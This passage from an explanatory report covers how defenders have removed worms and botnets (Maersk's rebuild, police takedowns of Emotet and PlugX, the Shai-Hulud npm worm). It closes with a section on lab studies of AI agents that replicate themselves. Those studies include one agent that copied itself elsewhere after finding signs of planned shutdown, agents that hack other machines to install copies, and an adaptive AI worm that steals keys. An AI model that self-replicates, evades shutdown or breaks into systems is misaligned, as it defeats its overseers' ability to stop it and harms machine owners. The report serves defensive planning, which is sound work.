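Luck kept the damage from both worms much lower than it could have been. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion without its kill switch, as could NotPetya if it had spread between networks as well as within them.

### One owner or millions

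Maersk could order its employees to hand over their computers, wipe them without asking, and discipline anyone who kept an old one. Nobody had that power over the computers that kept contacting the WannaCry address. They belonged to many people and organisations in 194 countries, and Kryptos Logic could only offer them a free service for checking whether their addresses were on its list.

Maersk rebuilt about 60,000 computers in five weeks. If the same number of infected computers had belonged to strangers, and that number had declined at Conficker's median rate of 0.009 per week, it would have taken ln(60,000)/0.009, or about 1,220 weeks (more than 23 years), to fall to one.

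England's National Health Service (NHS) falls in between. Its hospitals belong to more than 200 separate trusts and most family doctors run their own practices, though it looks like one organisation from outside. The central NHS technology body sent urgent warnings to install the patch in March and April 2017, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether anyone had done so, according to Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report*. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts. It locked 37 of them out of their devices, and others had switched systems off as a precaution. It also infected 595 doctors' practices.

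The stop switch didn't end the work for the NHS, which was still finding out four months after the outbreak which of its organisations WannaCry had reached. Between 15 May and mid-September, the central bodies found another 92 NHS organisations contacting the WannaCry address, according to the National Audit Office. Some of these contacts may have come from security staff testing the address, so 92 is an upper limit.

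Ownership may not be the only reason Maersk was so much faster. NotPetya had already destroyed its computers, so Maersk lost nothing more by wiping them, and it couldn't operate normally until it had replaced them. The owner of a computer with a silent copy of WannaCry had nothing obvious to gain from cleaning it. TSMC's infections seem to have left its data intact, but they had stopped its factories, so it was also under heavy pressure, and it recovered in about three days. Companies infected with Conficker also had full authority over their computers, yet the worm often returned for years, partly because it rarely stopped anyone from working.

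A rogue AI agent trying to keep running would have good reason to avoid the kind of damage that made Maersk act. An owner who suspected an agent was present could still use Maersk's method, which doesn't depend on finding it. The owner would need authority over every machine, clean copies that the agent couldn't reach, and a willingness to stop work for days on a suspicion.

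## Emotet and PlugX, removed remotely by police

Maersk could clean its computers quickly because it owned them. Police have also deleted malware from thousands of computers they didn't own, without going to the computers or asking the owners first. They do this by taking over the server that sends commands to the malware, then using it to send a removal command.

Remote removal can clean a computer within minutes of its next contact with the malware's server, but it has had mixed results. Police deleted the Emotet botnet in April 2021, and it was back by November. Their operations against PlugX, a worm its operators had abandoned, reached only a small part of the infected computers.

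### How remote deletion works

Police can get control of a botnet's server by seizing it, by working with police in the country where it is located, or by taking over an address that the operators no longer use. They also have to work out how the malware communicates with the server, so that they can send commands the malware will accept as genuine.

The command police send depends on the malware. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. Emotet regularly downloaded updates, so police replaced an update with a file of their own. The FBI did something similar in 2023 with Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Courthouse News reports that the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic through its own servers and used them to make the infected computers download an uninstaller.

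Unlike Welchia, the worm that installed patches, these removal commands don't spread by themselves. A computer receives one only if it is switched on, connected to the internet and still contacting the server. The malware must also accept commands from whoever controls the server, which Conficker did not. A rogue AI agent might not take commands from a server at all, in which case police couldn't remove it this way.

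### The legal authority in the United States

Changing a stranger's computer without permission is normally a crime. US authorities treat deleting the malware as a search and seizure, which a judge can authorize with a warrant because the malware is evidence of a crime and the tool used to commit it.

Until 2016 a judge could usually authorise such searches only within one court district, but botnets span many districts. Justia's *United States v. Werdene* (2018) describes how the FBI used a single warrant from Virginia to search the computers of thousands of visitors to a child abuse forum. An appeals court found that the warrant had exceeded the territorial limits then in force, but it allowed the evidence. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country if they are in at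 least five districts.

Before the change, the government had used other legal means to disable botnets. It combined seizure warrants with a civil complaint and a temporary restraining order against Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers, according to CircleID's *Major International Botnet Disabled Says US Department of Justice* (2011). In April 2021, the US Department of Justice (2021) used the new rule to seek permission to uninstall hackers' backdoors from privately owned Microsoft email servers.

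Each Emotet and PlugX warrant ran for only 14 days. Police have to wait for infected computers to make contact, so a long cleanup needs successive warrants.

### The Emotet takedown

Emotet spread mainly through email attachments and links that people had to open, so it was less of a worm than Conficker or WannaCry. Its operators rented out access to infected networks, and other criminals used that access to install ransomware or steal bank passwords. In 2017, Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, according to *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), an FBI agent's request to a court in that state.

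In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers (Eurojust and Europol, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). The servers were in three layers. The outer ones were mostly web servers, hacked without their owners' knowledge, that relayed messages to inner servers the criminals rented. Police got into some of the inner servers and replaced the Emotet software on one of them with their own file. Infected computers tried to contact the servers about every 15 minutes and downloaded the file as a routine update.

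At first the file left Emotet on the computer but cut it off from its operators, which is called containment when dealing with worms. It did this by changing the encryption keys and replacing the list of Emotet's servers with a list of police servers. The police servers sent no commands, but recorded each computer's address so that authorities could notify the owner.

Police removed Emotet from infected computers on 25 April 2021, according to CPO Magazine's *Emotet Malware Taken Down By Global Law Enforcement Effort*. The three-month gap left time to trace and warn owners, many of whom had other malware as well. Newman's application states that the file did not remove malware that had already arrived through Emotet.

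How many computers police cleaned is uncertain. According to CPO Magazine's headline, police sent the removal file to 1.6 million devices, but Newman gives that figure as the number infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021. More than 45,000 of those appeared to be in the United States and still infected. By 19 February, after more than three weeks, only about 2,000 American computers, roughly 4% of the 45,000, had received the police file.

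Some of the others had probably been switched off, cleaned or replaced. Police had also identified the computers by their internet addresses over almost ten months, so some may be counted more than once in the 45,000. Even so, Newman told the court that thousands of computers known to have been infected had not yet received the file. There seems to be no official count of how many received it by April.

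### Emotet's return

Emotet reappeared in November 2021, less than seven months after the deletion. Computers infected with TrickBot, a separate botnet, downloaded a new version of Emotet, so its return didn't depend on any surviving copies. The new version soon began sending malicious emails again.

The takedown left the operators with most of what they needed to start over. Ukrainian police identified two people who took part in the scheme, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021), and ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* reports two arrests. But somebody still had Emotet's source code, the knowledge to run it, and access to computers that other malware controlled. Emotet had often installed TrickBot, so some of the computers used for the relaunch may have been its earlier victims, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

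As with the Mirai variants in Griffioen's study, the operators could rebuild the botnet with new infections. The police operation kept Emotet out of use for nearly ten months, which greatly benefited the companies it would otherwise have attacked. To shut it down permanently, police would have had to arrest the operators or cut off their access to other botnets.

### PlugX after its operators left

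Chinese hacking groups have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, since at least 2008. A version from 2020 also copies itself onto USB drives, which lets it reach computers that are not connected to the internet and carry files out of them. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* attributes this version to Mustang Panda, a group the FBI believes the Chinese government pays. The drives spread it to far more computers than its operators could plausibly have meant to target.

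Many copies received commands from a single internet address. By September 2023 the operators were no longer using it, and two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, report that between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted their sinkhole each day over the next six months, and more than 2.5 million did so in total, from over 170 countries. About 15 countries had more than 80% of the infections, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. Candid.Technology lists Nigeria, India, China and Iran as the most affected.

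The daily count is the better estimate of the botnet's size. If the same computers connected every day and their addresses changed about once a week, roughly 100,000 addresses a day would add up to 2.5 million in six months. Aimé and Meslay called it "essentially a small botnet". The daily count could still miss infected computers, because the sinkhole covered only one of four known control servers and could not detect computers that never went online.

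PlugX was still dangerous without its operators. It did not check who sent its commands, so anyone who acquired the address, or who could intercept traffic to it, could control the infected computers. Sekoia could stop others from acquiring the address by keeping it, but could not stop them from intercepting the traffic. Aimé and Meslay therefore argued for deleting PlugX instead of just holding the address.

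### Two ways to delete PlugX

Sekoia offered governments a choice between two methods. The first was PlugX's own deletion command, which requires sending only one message to each infected computer, and the same message works on all of them. However, it does nothing to infected USB drives, even those plugged in at the time.

The second was a small program that also cleans any infected drive attached to the computer. PlugX hides the owner's files in a folder on the drive, so the program moves them back. It also deletes PlugX and the files it had collected for the hackers to steal.

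Aimé and Meslay described this method as "very intrusive". It runs new code on someone else's computer and rearranges their files, so a mistake could erase some of the owner's data. Deleting the collected files also destroys evidence of what the hackers were trying to take. The method cleans only drives that are plugged in when the command arrives, because the program doesn't stay on the computer to clean drives plugged in later.

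Most of the countries' deletions used the simpler command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. This reduced the risk of damage but left the infected drives in circulation.

### The French and American operations

Sekoia might have broken the law in many of the affected countries by deleting the malware on its own authority, so it left the decision to each government and built a website where officials could choose which of their networks to clean. French authorities launched the operation on 18 July 2024. The Paris prosecutor's office soon reported that about a hundred victims in six European countries had benefited, according to The Hacker News (2024).

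Thirty-four countries asked for lists of their infected addresses and 22 were interested in deletion, but only ten went through with it. By late December, Sekoia had sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 addresses, equal to about 6% of the number that had been contacting the sinkhole on a single day. Sekoia explained that the participating countries were not the most infected ones, and that some had selected only certain networks.

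Each address received almost 11 messages on average. This could be because many computers shared one address, or because computers were reinfected with PlugX from a drive after each deletion. The totals don't show which was more common.

The FBI obtained its first PlugX warrant on 28 August 2024. By then, French police controlled the server that infected computers contacted. Whenever a computer made contact, the server requested the computer's internet address and, if the address was American, sent the deletion command. The command removed PlugX's files and the settings that started it with Windows. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions.

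The last of the nine warrants expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, published later that month. That is about 9% of the at least 45,000 American IP addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. But many of those addresses probably belonged to computers already counted under an earlier address, so the FBI may have reached a far larger share of the infected computers.

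In December, after more than 15 weeks of deletions, the FBI told the court that it was still disinfecting computers at "a consistent rate". If it had been working through a fixed group of computers that were regularly online, the daily number should have fallen as fewer remained. The steady rate suggests that other computers kept turning up, either because their owners rarely switched them on or because USB drives were still infecting them. The FBI also said that numerous American computers were still infected, and the final warrant covered only two more weeks.

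### Why PlugX can return

The deletion command can't reach a computer that never goes online or an infected USB drive in a drawer, where it may sit for years. If someone opens that drive on a cleaned computer, PlugX can install itself again. The command doesn't make a computer immune, and no patch closes this route, because PlugX relies on the way computers normally handle USB drives.

Limiting infections would therefore require a sinkhole that kept deleting PlugX indefinitely, with legal permission to do so. After 3 January 2025, an American computer that caught PlugX again could still contact the server, but the FBI no longer had a warrant to clean it. Aimé and Meslay considered the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it spreads.

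### Objections to remote deletion

The most common objection is that police change people's property without their consent. In comments on Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), one reader argued that only an emergency could justify this, and that malware that had been around for years was not an emergency. Another replied that cutting off the customer's internet connection, the alternative under discussion, would disable every device in the home and still leave the computer infected.

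Asking owners first would be slow, because police usually know only an internet address and have to go through the provider to find the owner. The Conficker and Mirai cases also suggest that many owners would not respond. The FBI instead needed a judge's approval before it began, and it notified owners afterwards through their internet providers.

The FBI also argued that early notice would give the hackers a chance to change the malware. This is a good argument when a botnet is active, as Emotet was, but it was much weaker for PlugX. French police already controlled the server, and the French authorities had announced their own cleanup weeks before the first American warrant. The FBI could probably have notified owners much sooner without losing anything.

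Damage to data is less of a concern when the malware has its own deletion command, since that command removes only what the malware installed. The FBI's tests are reassuring, although they can't have covered every combination of software on thousands of computers. Sekoia's second method was riskier, so countries had good reason to use it rarely.

Deletion can also destroy evidence that an owner needs to find out what the hackers did. Police can copy files first, as the US Department of Justice did in 2024 when it removed stolen data and malicious files from routers that Russian military hackers were using. But copying files means that police search the owner's device more thoroughly. The PlugX warrant prohibited the FBI from copying the contents of anyone's computer, which protected the owners' privacy but prevented the FBI from preserving evidence this way.

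The hardest problem is acting on computers in other countries, because a judge in Pennsylvania has no authority over a computer in Nigeria. The FBI limited its PlugX commands to American addresses. When the US Department of Justice disabled Snake, a Russian spying tool, in 2023, it left victims abroad to their own authorities and offered those authorities guidance. Such limits respect other countries' laws but greatly reduce the number of computers cleaned, as the PlugX figures show. Police were less cautious with Emotet. Infected computers worldwide downloaded the police file, although only eight countries took part in the operation. Newman sought an American warrant "out of an abundance of caution", because foreign police had placed the file on a server overseas.

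### Similar operations in 2026

In April 2026, the FBI sent commands to thousands of home and small-office routers that Russian military hackers had taken over to steal passwords. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the owners did not know beforehand. The hackers had changed the settings that routers use to look up websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers* reports that the commands collected evidence of this and reset the settings.

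Other operations that year only cut infected machines off from the criminals controlling them. In March, authorities seized 23 servers of SocksEscort, a service that sold access to people's home internet connections. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced that this had disconnected a million infected modems from the criminal network, but did not mention removing the malware from them.

On 31 August, authorities and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Sality, a botnet that had been running since 2003. Sality had no central server to seize. Its infected machines passed commands to one another, and each kept a list of others to contact. CrowdStrike manipulated these lists so that the operator permanently lost access to the machines (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). *Peer Pressure* (CrowdStrike, 2026) reports more than 15,000 infected machines.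 The malware stayed on them, and the non-profit Shadowserver began working with internet providers to find the owners. A botnet without a central server can therefore be contained, but containing this one took until 2026, and the cleanup still depended on the slow method used for Conficker.

In November, US authorities and their partners removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers. Criminals used this malware to get into computers and sell the access to ransomware gangs, and it had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The servers included hacked websites that helped spread the malware, so cleaning them could prevent many more infections than cleaning the same number of ordinary computers. The cleanup will last only if the websites' owners also close the holes that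 let the criminals in. The Justice Department gave victims a similar warning in *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* (2022), after it removed the Russian malware Cyclops Blink from the devices that controlled a botnet.

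## Shai-Hulud and other worms that spread through software packages

Shai-Hulud spreads through npm, an online library of ready-made code that programmers use in their own software. The worm appeared in September 2025, returned on a larger scale that November, and had several successors in 2026. One company, GitHub, owns npm and can delete anything in it, so defenders had a central point of control that they lacked with Conficker and Mirai. In November they removed the most widely used infected packages within hours. But the worm had stolen passwords and other credentials from thousands of computers, and hundreds of those credentials still worked a month later.

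### How a worm travels through a package registry

Programmers build most programs partly from packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published for common tasks. Many packages depend on other packages. Package registries store packages and deliver them on request. The largest registry is npm, and GitHub reports that developers publish more than 30,000 packages there every day.

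Developers often use a publishing key, a long code that works like a password, to release new versions of a package automatically. When someone installs an infected package, Shai-Hulud searches the computer for such keys. If it finds one, it releases infected versions of that developer's packages, and anyone who installs those can pass the worm on in the same way. It also takes other keys, such as those for cloud servers and GitHub's main service, where developers store their code in folders called repositories.

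Often this happens without anyone typing a command, because companies use build systems that automatically download packages and assemble software from them. In the November outbreak, only 23% of infections were on developers' own computers, according to *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz.

### The first wave, September 2025

The first known infected package appeared on npm at 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025, according to the security company ReversingLabs. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says the company received its first warning the same day. On 15 September Socket (2025), another security company, described the attack publicly and listed about 40 infected packages. By the next day it had counted nearly 500.

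npm had removed the first 40 or so by 16 September, as Kurmi (2025), in *ctrl/tinycolor and 40+ NPM Packages Compromised*, reported. GitHub eventually removed more than 500 and blocked new uploads that contained the worm's known code. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, also gives a figure of over 500 packages. On the same day, however, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) put it at just over 180. The larger figure probably counts versions, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 infected versions of them.

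ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) reports that the attackers started Shai-Hulud with npm keys that had leaked in an earlier attack, known as s1ngularity. Victims responded quickly this time, and Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) found that most of the newly leaked keys no longer worked. But 37 still worked, mainly keys to GitHub, and the worm was still leaking more.

### The second wave, November 2025

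The second wave began on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages with over 20 million combined weekly downloads. This version published the keys it stole in new public GitHub repositories, and Wiz collected more than 30,000 of these repositories.

Three of the affected organisations, all makers of tools for software developers, published detailed timelines. Padhy's *Shai-Hulud* gives AsyncAPI's timeline, and Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* gives Postman's. ilert's *Postmortem Library* summarises PostHog's.

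| Organisation | First infected version (UTC) | Time until someone noticed | Time until removal from npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncAPI | 03:58 | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| PostHog | 04:11 | Under 5½ hours | 5½ hours |
| Postman | About 05:00 | 3 hours | 6 or 11 hours |

Postman's summary gives six hours, but its timeline shows npm removing the last four packages nearly 11 hours after the worm published them.

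Shai-Hulud released infected packages much faster than they could be removed. With one key from Postman's build system, it released three infected versions of each of 17 packages in 15 minutes. Postman cancelled the key within half an hour of noticing the attack, but removing the packages took longer. npm doesn't let publishers delete a package that others depend on, so Postman and AsyncAPI both had to ask npm's staff to do it. GitHub also has a person check each suspected package before removal, because it calculates that even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

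Removing the packages largely contained the worm. It created over 25,000 repositories of stolen data on the first day, but only 100 to 200 a day afterwards. Two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, had caused over 60% of the infections.

### Why deleting the packages did not finish the job

New repositories kept appearing at a rate of 100 to 200 a day for a month. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* traced more than 90% of them to a single infected add-on for code editors, also from AsyncAPI. The add-on's registry had withdrawn the infected version, 1.0.1, and gone back to 1.0.0. But editors update only to a higher version number, so those with 1.0.1 kept it. On 23 December Wiz reported the problem to AsyncAPI, which released a clean version, 1.1.0, the next day. Editors installed it automatically, and by 29 December the number of new repositories had dropped to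 a handful a day.

The one-day fix could therefore have been made at any time that month if someone had identified the cause. The add-on's publisher could reach nearly all of the affected computers at once, as police did with Emotet, whereas Conficker's slow decline depended on thousands of owners acting separately.

About 5% of the remaining infections came from stored copies of the packages. Many companies keep their own copies of npm packages, partly for security, and some build systems use stored copies to save time. Some of these sources kept supplying infected versions for weeks after npm deleted them.

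The stolen keys were a bigger problem, since deleting a package doesn't stop anyone from using a key it has already stolen. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found 33,185 different secrets in the published data, and 3,760 worked when it tested them. On 1 December, a week after the outbreak, Wiz found that over 60% of the leaked npm keys were still valid. By 28 December the picture varied greatly by type:

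| Type of key | Share cancelled by 28 December | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Over 95% | Dozens |
| npm | Over 90% | About a dozen |
| Cloud servers | About 50% | Hundreds |
| AI services | Low | Over 200 |
| Other business software | Low | Dozens |

If all the npm keys worked at the start, these figures give them a half-life of about ten days. For cloud keys it was about five weeks. Owners may not have cancelled all the npm keys themselves, because npm was due to cancel its older type of key on 9 December anyway, according to the security company Corgea. Victims had to cancel most other keys themselves.

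Even five weeks is fast compared with ordinary leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found that 64% of the working keys it had detected in public repositories in 2022 were still valid four years later, a half-life of about six years. The company attributes this to the risk that replacing a key will break a running system. So the publicity around Shai-Hulud probably sped up the response, much as Slapper and Code Red prompted people to install patches.

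Anyone could download the stolen keys while the repositories were public. The worm often published one victim's data under another victim's account, so a company would have needed to search all the repositories, not just those in its own accounts, to find out whether it was affected.

This probably led to at least one theft. On 25 December the cryptocurency company Trust Wallet reported that criminals had stolen $7 million through a malicious update to its browser extension. Wiz found that the worm had leaked the company's keys for GitHub and for the Chrome Web Store, which distributes the extension. Trust Wallet later said it had "high confidence" that the theft was likely related to the November outbreak. The thieves had a month to use the keys, and npm had deleted the packages long before the theft.

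GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can also save stolen keys and start a new outbreak weeks or months later. In the SIS model, deleting packages lowers the growth rate β, but the saved keys let an attacker add new infections from outside, as the operators of Mirai do. Installing updates doesn't help against stolen keys, just as it didn't help against Conficker's password guessing.

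### What full recovery required

Trigger.dev, a software company, published an unusually complete account of its recovery. One of its engineers installed an infected package at about 20:27 UTC on 24 November, some 16 hours after the outbreak began. By then npm had removed the AsyncAPI, PostHog and Postman packages, so the engineer's computer probably got the worm either from a package npm had missed or from a stored copy. The company never identified the package.

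About two hours later, an attacker began using the engineer's GitHub account to copy the company's code. The attacker stayed for 17 hours and watched the engineer's work the next morning. Nobody noticed until the attacker started overwriting code and the company's chat channel filled with notifications. Staff then took four minutes to remove the account from their GitHub organisation, an hour to block its access to Amazon's cloud, and seven hours to restore 199 overwritten branches (parallel versions of the code).

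The next day, the engineer searched the files recovered from the laptop and found another key in the trash folder. It belonged to an app that could change customers' code. Trigger.dev replaced the key almost 29 hours after detecting the attack. The company found no sign that anyone had used the key but could not rule it out.

Trigger.dev took more than a day to deal with one infected laptop, even though it had found the laptop and knew what had infected it. The company's packages were not infected because the laptop held no npm publishing key and every release required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity.

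The official advice from NCSC New Zealand (2025) was to "immediately rotate all developer credentials", which means cancelling every key and issuing new ones. Kurmi's list covers keys for npm, GitHub and three cloud providers, plus any other secrets on the computer. Kurmi also tells victims to look for a file that the September version added to their repositories, because it could infect them again. The job has since grown, as the worm was searching 469 places for keys by September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

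Victims then had to rebuild their software from clean packages. Some failed because their own systems used infected packages that they had published themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes such cases, handled by the security company Sygnia, in which restarting a rebuilt system could set off the infection again. Sygnia advises rebuilding the whole build system from trusted sources, which is close to what Maersk did after NotPetya.

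The order of the removal steps can matter. Unit 42 found that a version from May 2026 regularly checked whether the GitHub key it had stolen still worked, and deleted the user's files if it didn't. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar trap in October. Victims therefore have to remove the worm, or at least disconnect the computer, before they cancel the key, and the attacker can keep using the key until then.

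There seems to be no count of how many victims completed all these steps. The closest substitute is Wiz's figures for cancelled keys, which suggest that many had not, since about half of the cloud keys still worked after five weeks.

### New publishing rules and the waves of 2026

After the first wave, GitHub announced that it would phase out long-lived publishing keys. Developers would have to use two-factor authentication, a key that expires after seven days, or "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts releases directly from a project's build system without a stored key. The second wave arrived two months later, before the old keys had expired. AsyncAPI's key was three years old, and the project was still switching to trusted publishing.

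GitHub made further changes in 2026:

- Since May, publishers have been able to require a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication.
- Since June, npm has locked important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code.
- Version 12 of npm's software, announced in June, stops packages from running code during installation unless the user allows it. This could make a large difference, because 99% of the November infections began that way.
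- Since July, GitHub's automatic update tool has waited three days before suggesting a new version, which gives researchers time to find infected ones. Security fixes are exempt.

Worms continued to spread through npm all year. Unit 42 documented the waves from April to June:

| Date in 2026 | First target | Infected npm packages |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Bitwarden, a password manager | 1 |
| 29 April | SAP, business software | 4 |
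| 11 May | TanStack, web development tools | 169 within a day |
| 19 May | AntV, data visualisation tools | 323 within about an hour |
| 1 June | Red Hat, business software | At least 32 |

Someone published the worm's source code on 12 May, so different people may be behind the later waves. In August a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages with two billion monthly installs, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* puts the number at over 1,300, which may again be a count of versions.

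The attack on TanStack got past trusted publishing. The attackers took control of the project's build system and released infected packages through it, so they didn't need to steal a stored key. npm can attach a certificate showing which build system produced a package, and the infected packages had valid certificates because TanStack's system had produced them. The same thing happened with the Red Hat packages in June. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported another ten infected versions with valid certificates.

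Trusted publishing also had a flaw. It identifies a project by its repository's name, and an attacker could take over a name its owner had given up. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that GitHub now cancels unconfirmed links between packages and repositories after 48 hours.

npm's malware scanning has been unreliable too. In September 2026, a copy of the worm that researchers had already documented got through in four releases, as Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported. And in October, Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, still described worms that ran during installation and looked for keys that could publish without two-factor authentication, more than a year after GitHub had announced its plan.

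It is too early to judge the newest rules. The approval step is optional, and the protection in version 12 helps only people who have installed it. The outbreaks show no clear downward trend so far, with 796 infected packages in November 2025, 323 in the largest wave of May 2026 and at least 400 in August. Requiring a person to approve each release would probably have stopped most of the spread, since the worm depends on publishing faster than people can review. But it would slow down every legitimate release, including urgent security fixes, and many packages have only one or two volunteers to approve them.

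## AI agents that copy themselves to other machines

The worms described so far all followed instructions that a person wrote in advance, whereas an AI agent can work out for itself how to get into a machine and start a copy there. Four research groups had agents do this in laboratories between 2025 and October 2026, and all four got at least some working copies.

No one seems to have published measurements of how fast such copies could be removed, so there is no removal rate γ to compare with Conficker's or Mirai's. The experiments give some idea of how fast agents spread, and they show what a copy needs to run, which is useful for planning a cleanup.

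### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

The simplest test of self-replication does not require the agent to break into another machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 language models the same tools and told each to replicate itself, without telling it how. They counted an attempt as successful only if a separate copy was running at the end and responded to messages.

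Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each rate comes from only ten trials, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0% to 45% for the smaller model and 35% to 93% for the larger.

The conditions were easy because the agents ran in software containers on a single physical server and copied themselves to a target they had access to. However, the models were weaker than the best available at the time.

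Each copy had to be able to keep running without the original, so shutting down the first agent would not have stopped the others. The researchers also tested an agent that found signs, while doing unrelated work, that people planned to shut it down. In some runs it copied itself elsewhere first, although nobody had told it to. If agents outside the laboratory did the same, defenders would need to cut a machine's network connection before doing anything the agent could notice. Victims of Shai-Hulud faced a similar problem, because some versions deleted files when someone cancelled a stolen key.

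In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks, which covered obtaining resources, stealing a model's parameters, copying it to new machines and staying there for long periods. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving rapidly. This is compatible with the Fudan team's result, because that team provided the target machine and didn't require the copy to last.

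### Breaking in first

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by the security lab Palisade Research in May 2026, added a break-in to the task. The agents had to find a vulnerability in a web application on another machine, use it to get in, and start a working copy of themselves there.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
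| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, so an agent running on one can copy the whole model. GPT and Claude run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own parameters. The blog Live in the Future explains that the researchers had the GPT and Claude agents install a Qwen model instead. The 81% is how often Claude managed to start this weaker model on someone else's machine. Any further spread would depend on Qwen's abilities. Anthropic could cut off the original agent's access to Claude, but the Qwen copies would keep running.

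A successful copy could attack another machine, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes chains of copies forming this way. Each successful step took about 50 minutes, according to Live in the Future. If every attempt took that long and a third worked, the number of copies would double about every two hours.

Growth would almost certainly be slower outside the laboratory. Every target in the laboratory had a known type of security hole and a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) powerful enough to run the copy. Most computers lack one or both, so a real agent would have to search for suitable machines.

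### A worm that adapts to each machine

A month later, a team led by the University of Toronto tested a complete worm on a network of 33 virtual machines isolated from the internet (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The researchers set up the machines to resemble a company's servers, office computers and smart devices, and planted at least one security weakness in each. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

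The worm ran 15 times for seven days each, without human help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses per run, took full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which is the share of identified weaknesses that the worm managed to use.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer infected 90% of its targets worldwide in ten minutes. The AI worm was slower because each target required hundreds of requests to the model.

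At first the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly, by about three a day. The SIS model instead assumes that twice as many infected machines will infect twice as many others. One likely reason for the linear growth is that all the copies shared a fixed pool of GPUs that the researchers had provided, so each new copy added little computing power. A worm that took over GPUs as it spread might accelerate. But the researchers point out that a worm that started with a single GPU could also be slower than the one in the experiment.

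Most of the copies could not run a model, because only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs. In the worm's design, copies on the other 28 send their questions to a model on an infected GPU machine. Defenders could therefore stop those copies from planning new attacks by disconnecting every infected GPU machine. They would have to find every one of these machines, because a copy that loses access to one model can switch to another. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up a new working model in 22 of 32 attempts.

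Cleaning each machine would be harder than with most older worms. The worm could rewrite its own code, so the researchers didn't trust the records it kept and checked each machine independently. Antivirus software that looks for known files could miss a rewritten copy. The worm also added login keys to machines and reused stolen passwords, so deleting the program would leave it a way back in. As with Conficker and Shai-Hulud, defenders would have to cancel those keys and passwords too.

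The same behavior made the worm easy to detect, as did its regular contact with other infected machines. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help it hide, and they warn that a criminal could use the same model to plan how to avoid detection.

### Small models on cheap devices

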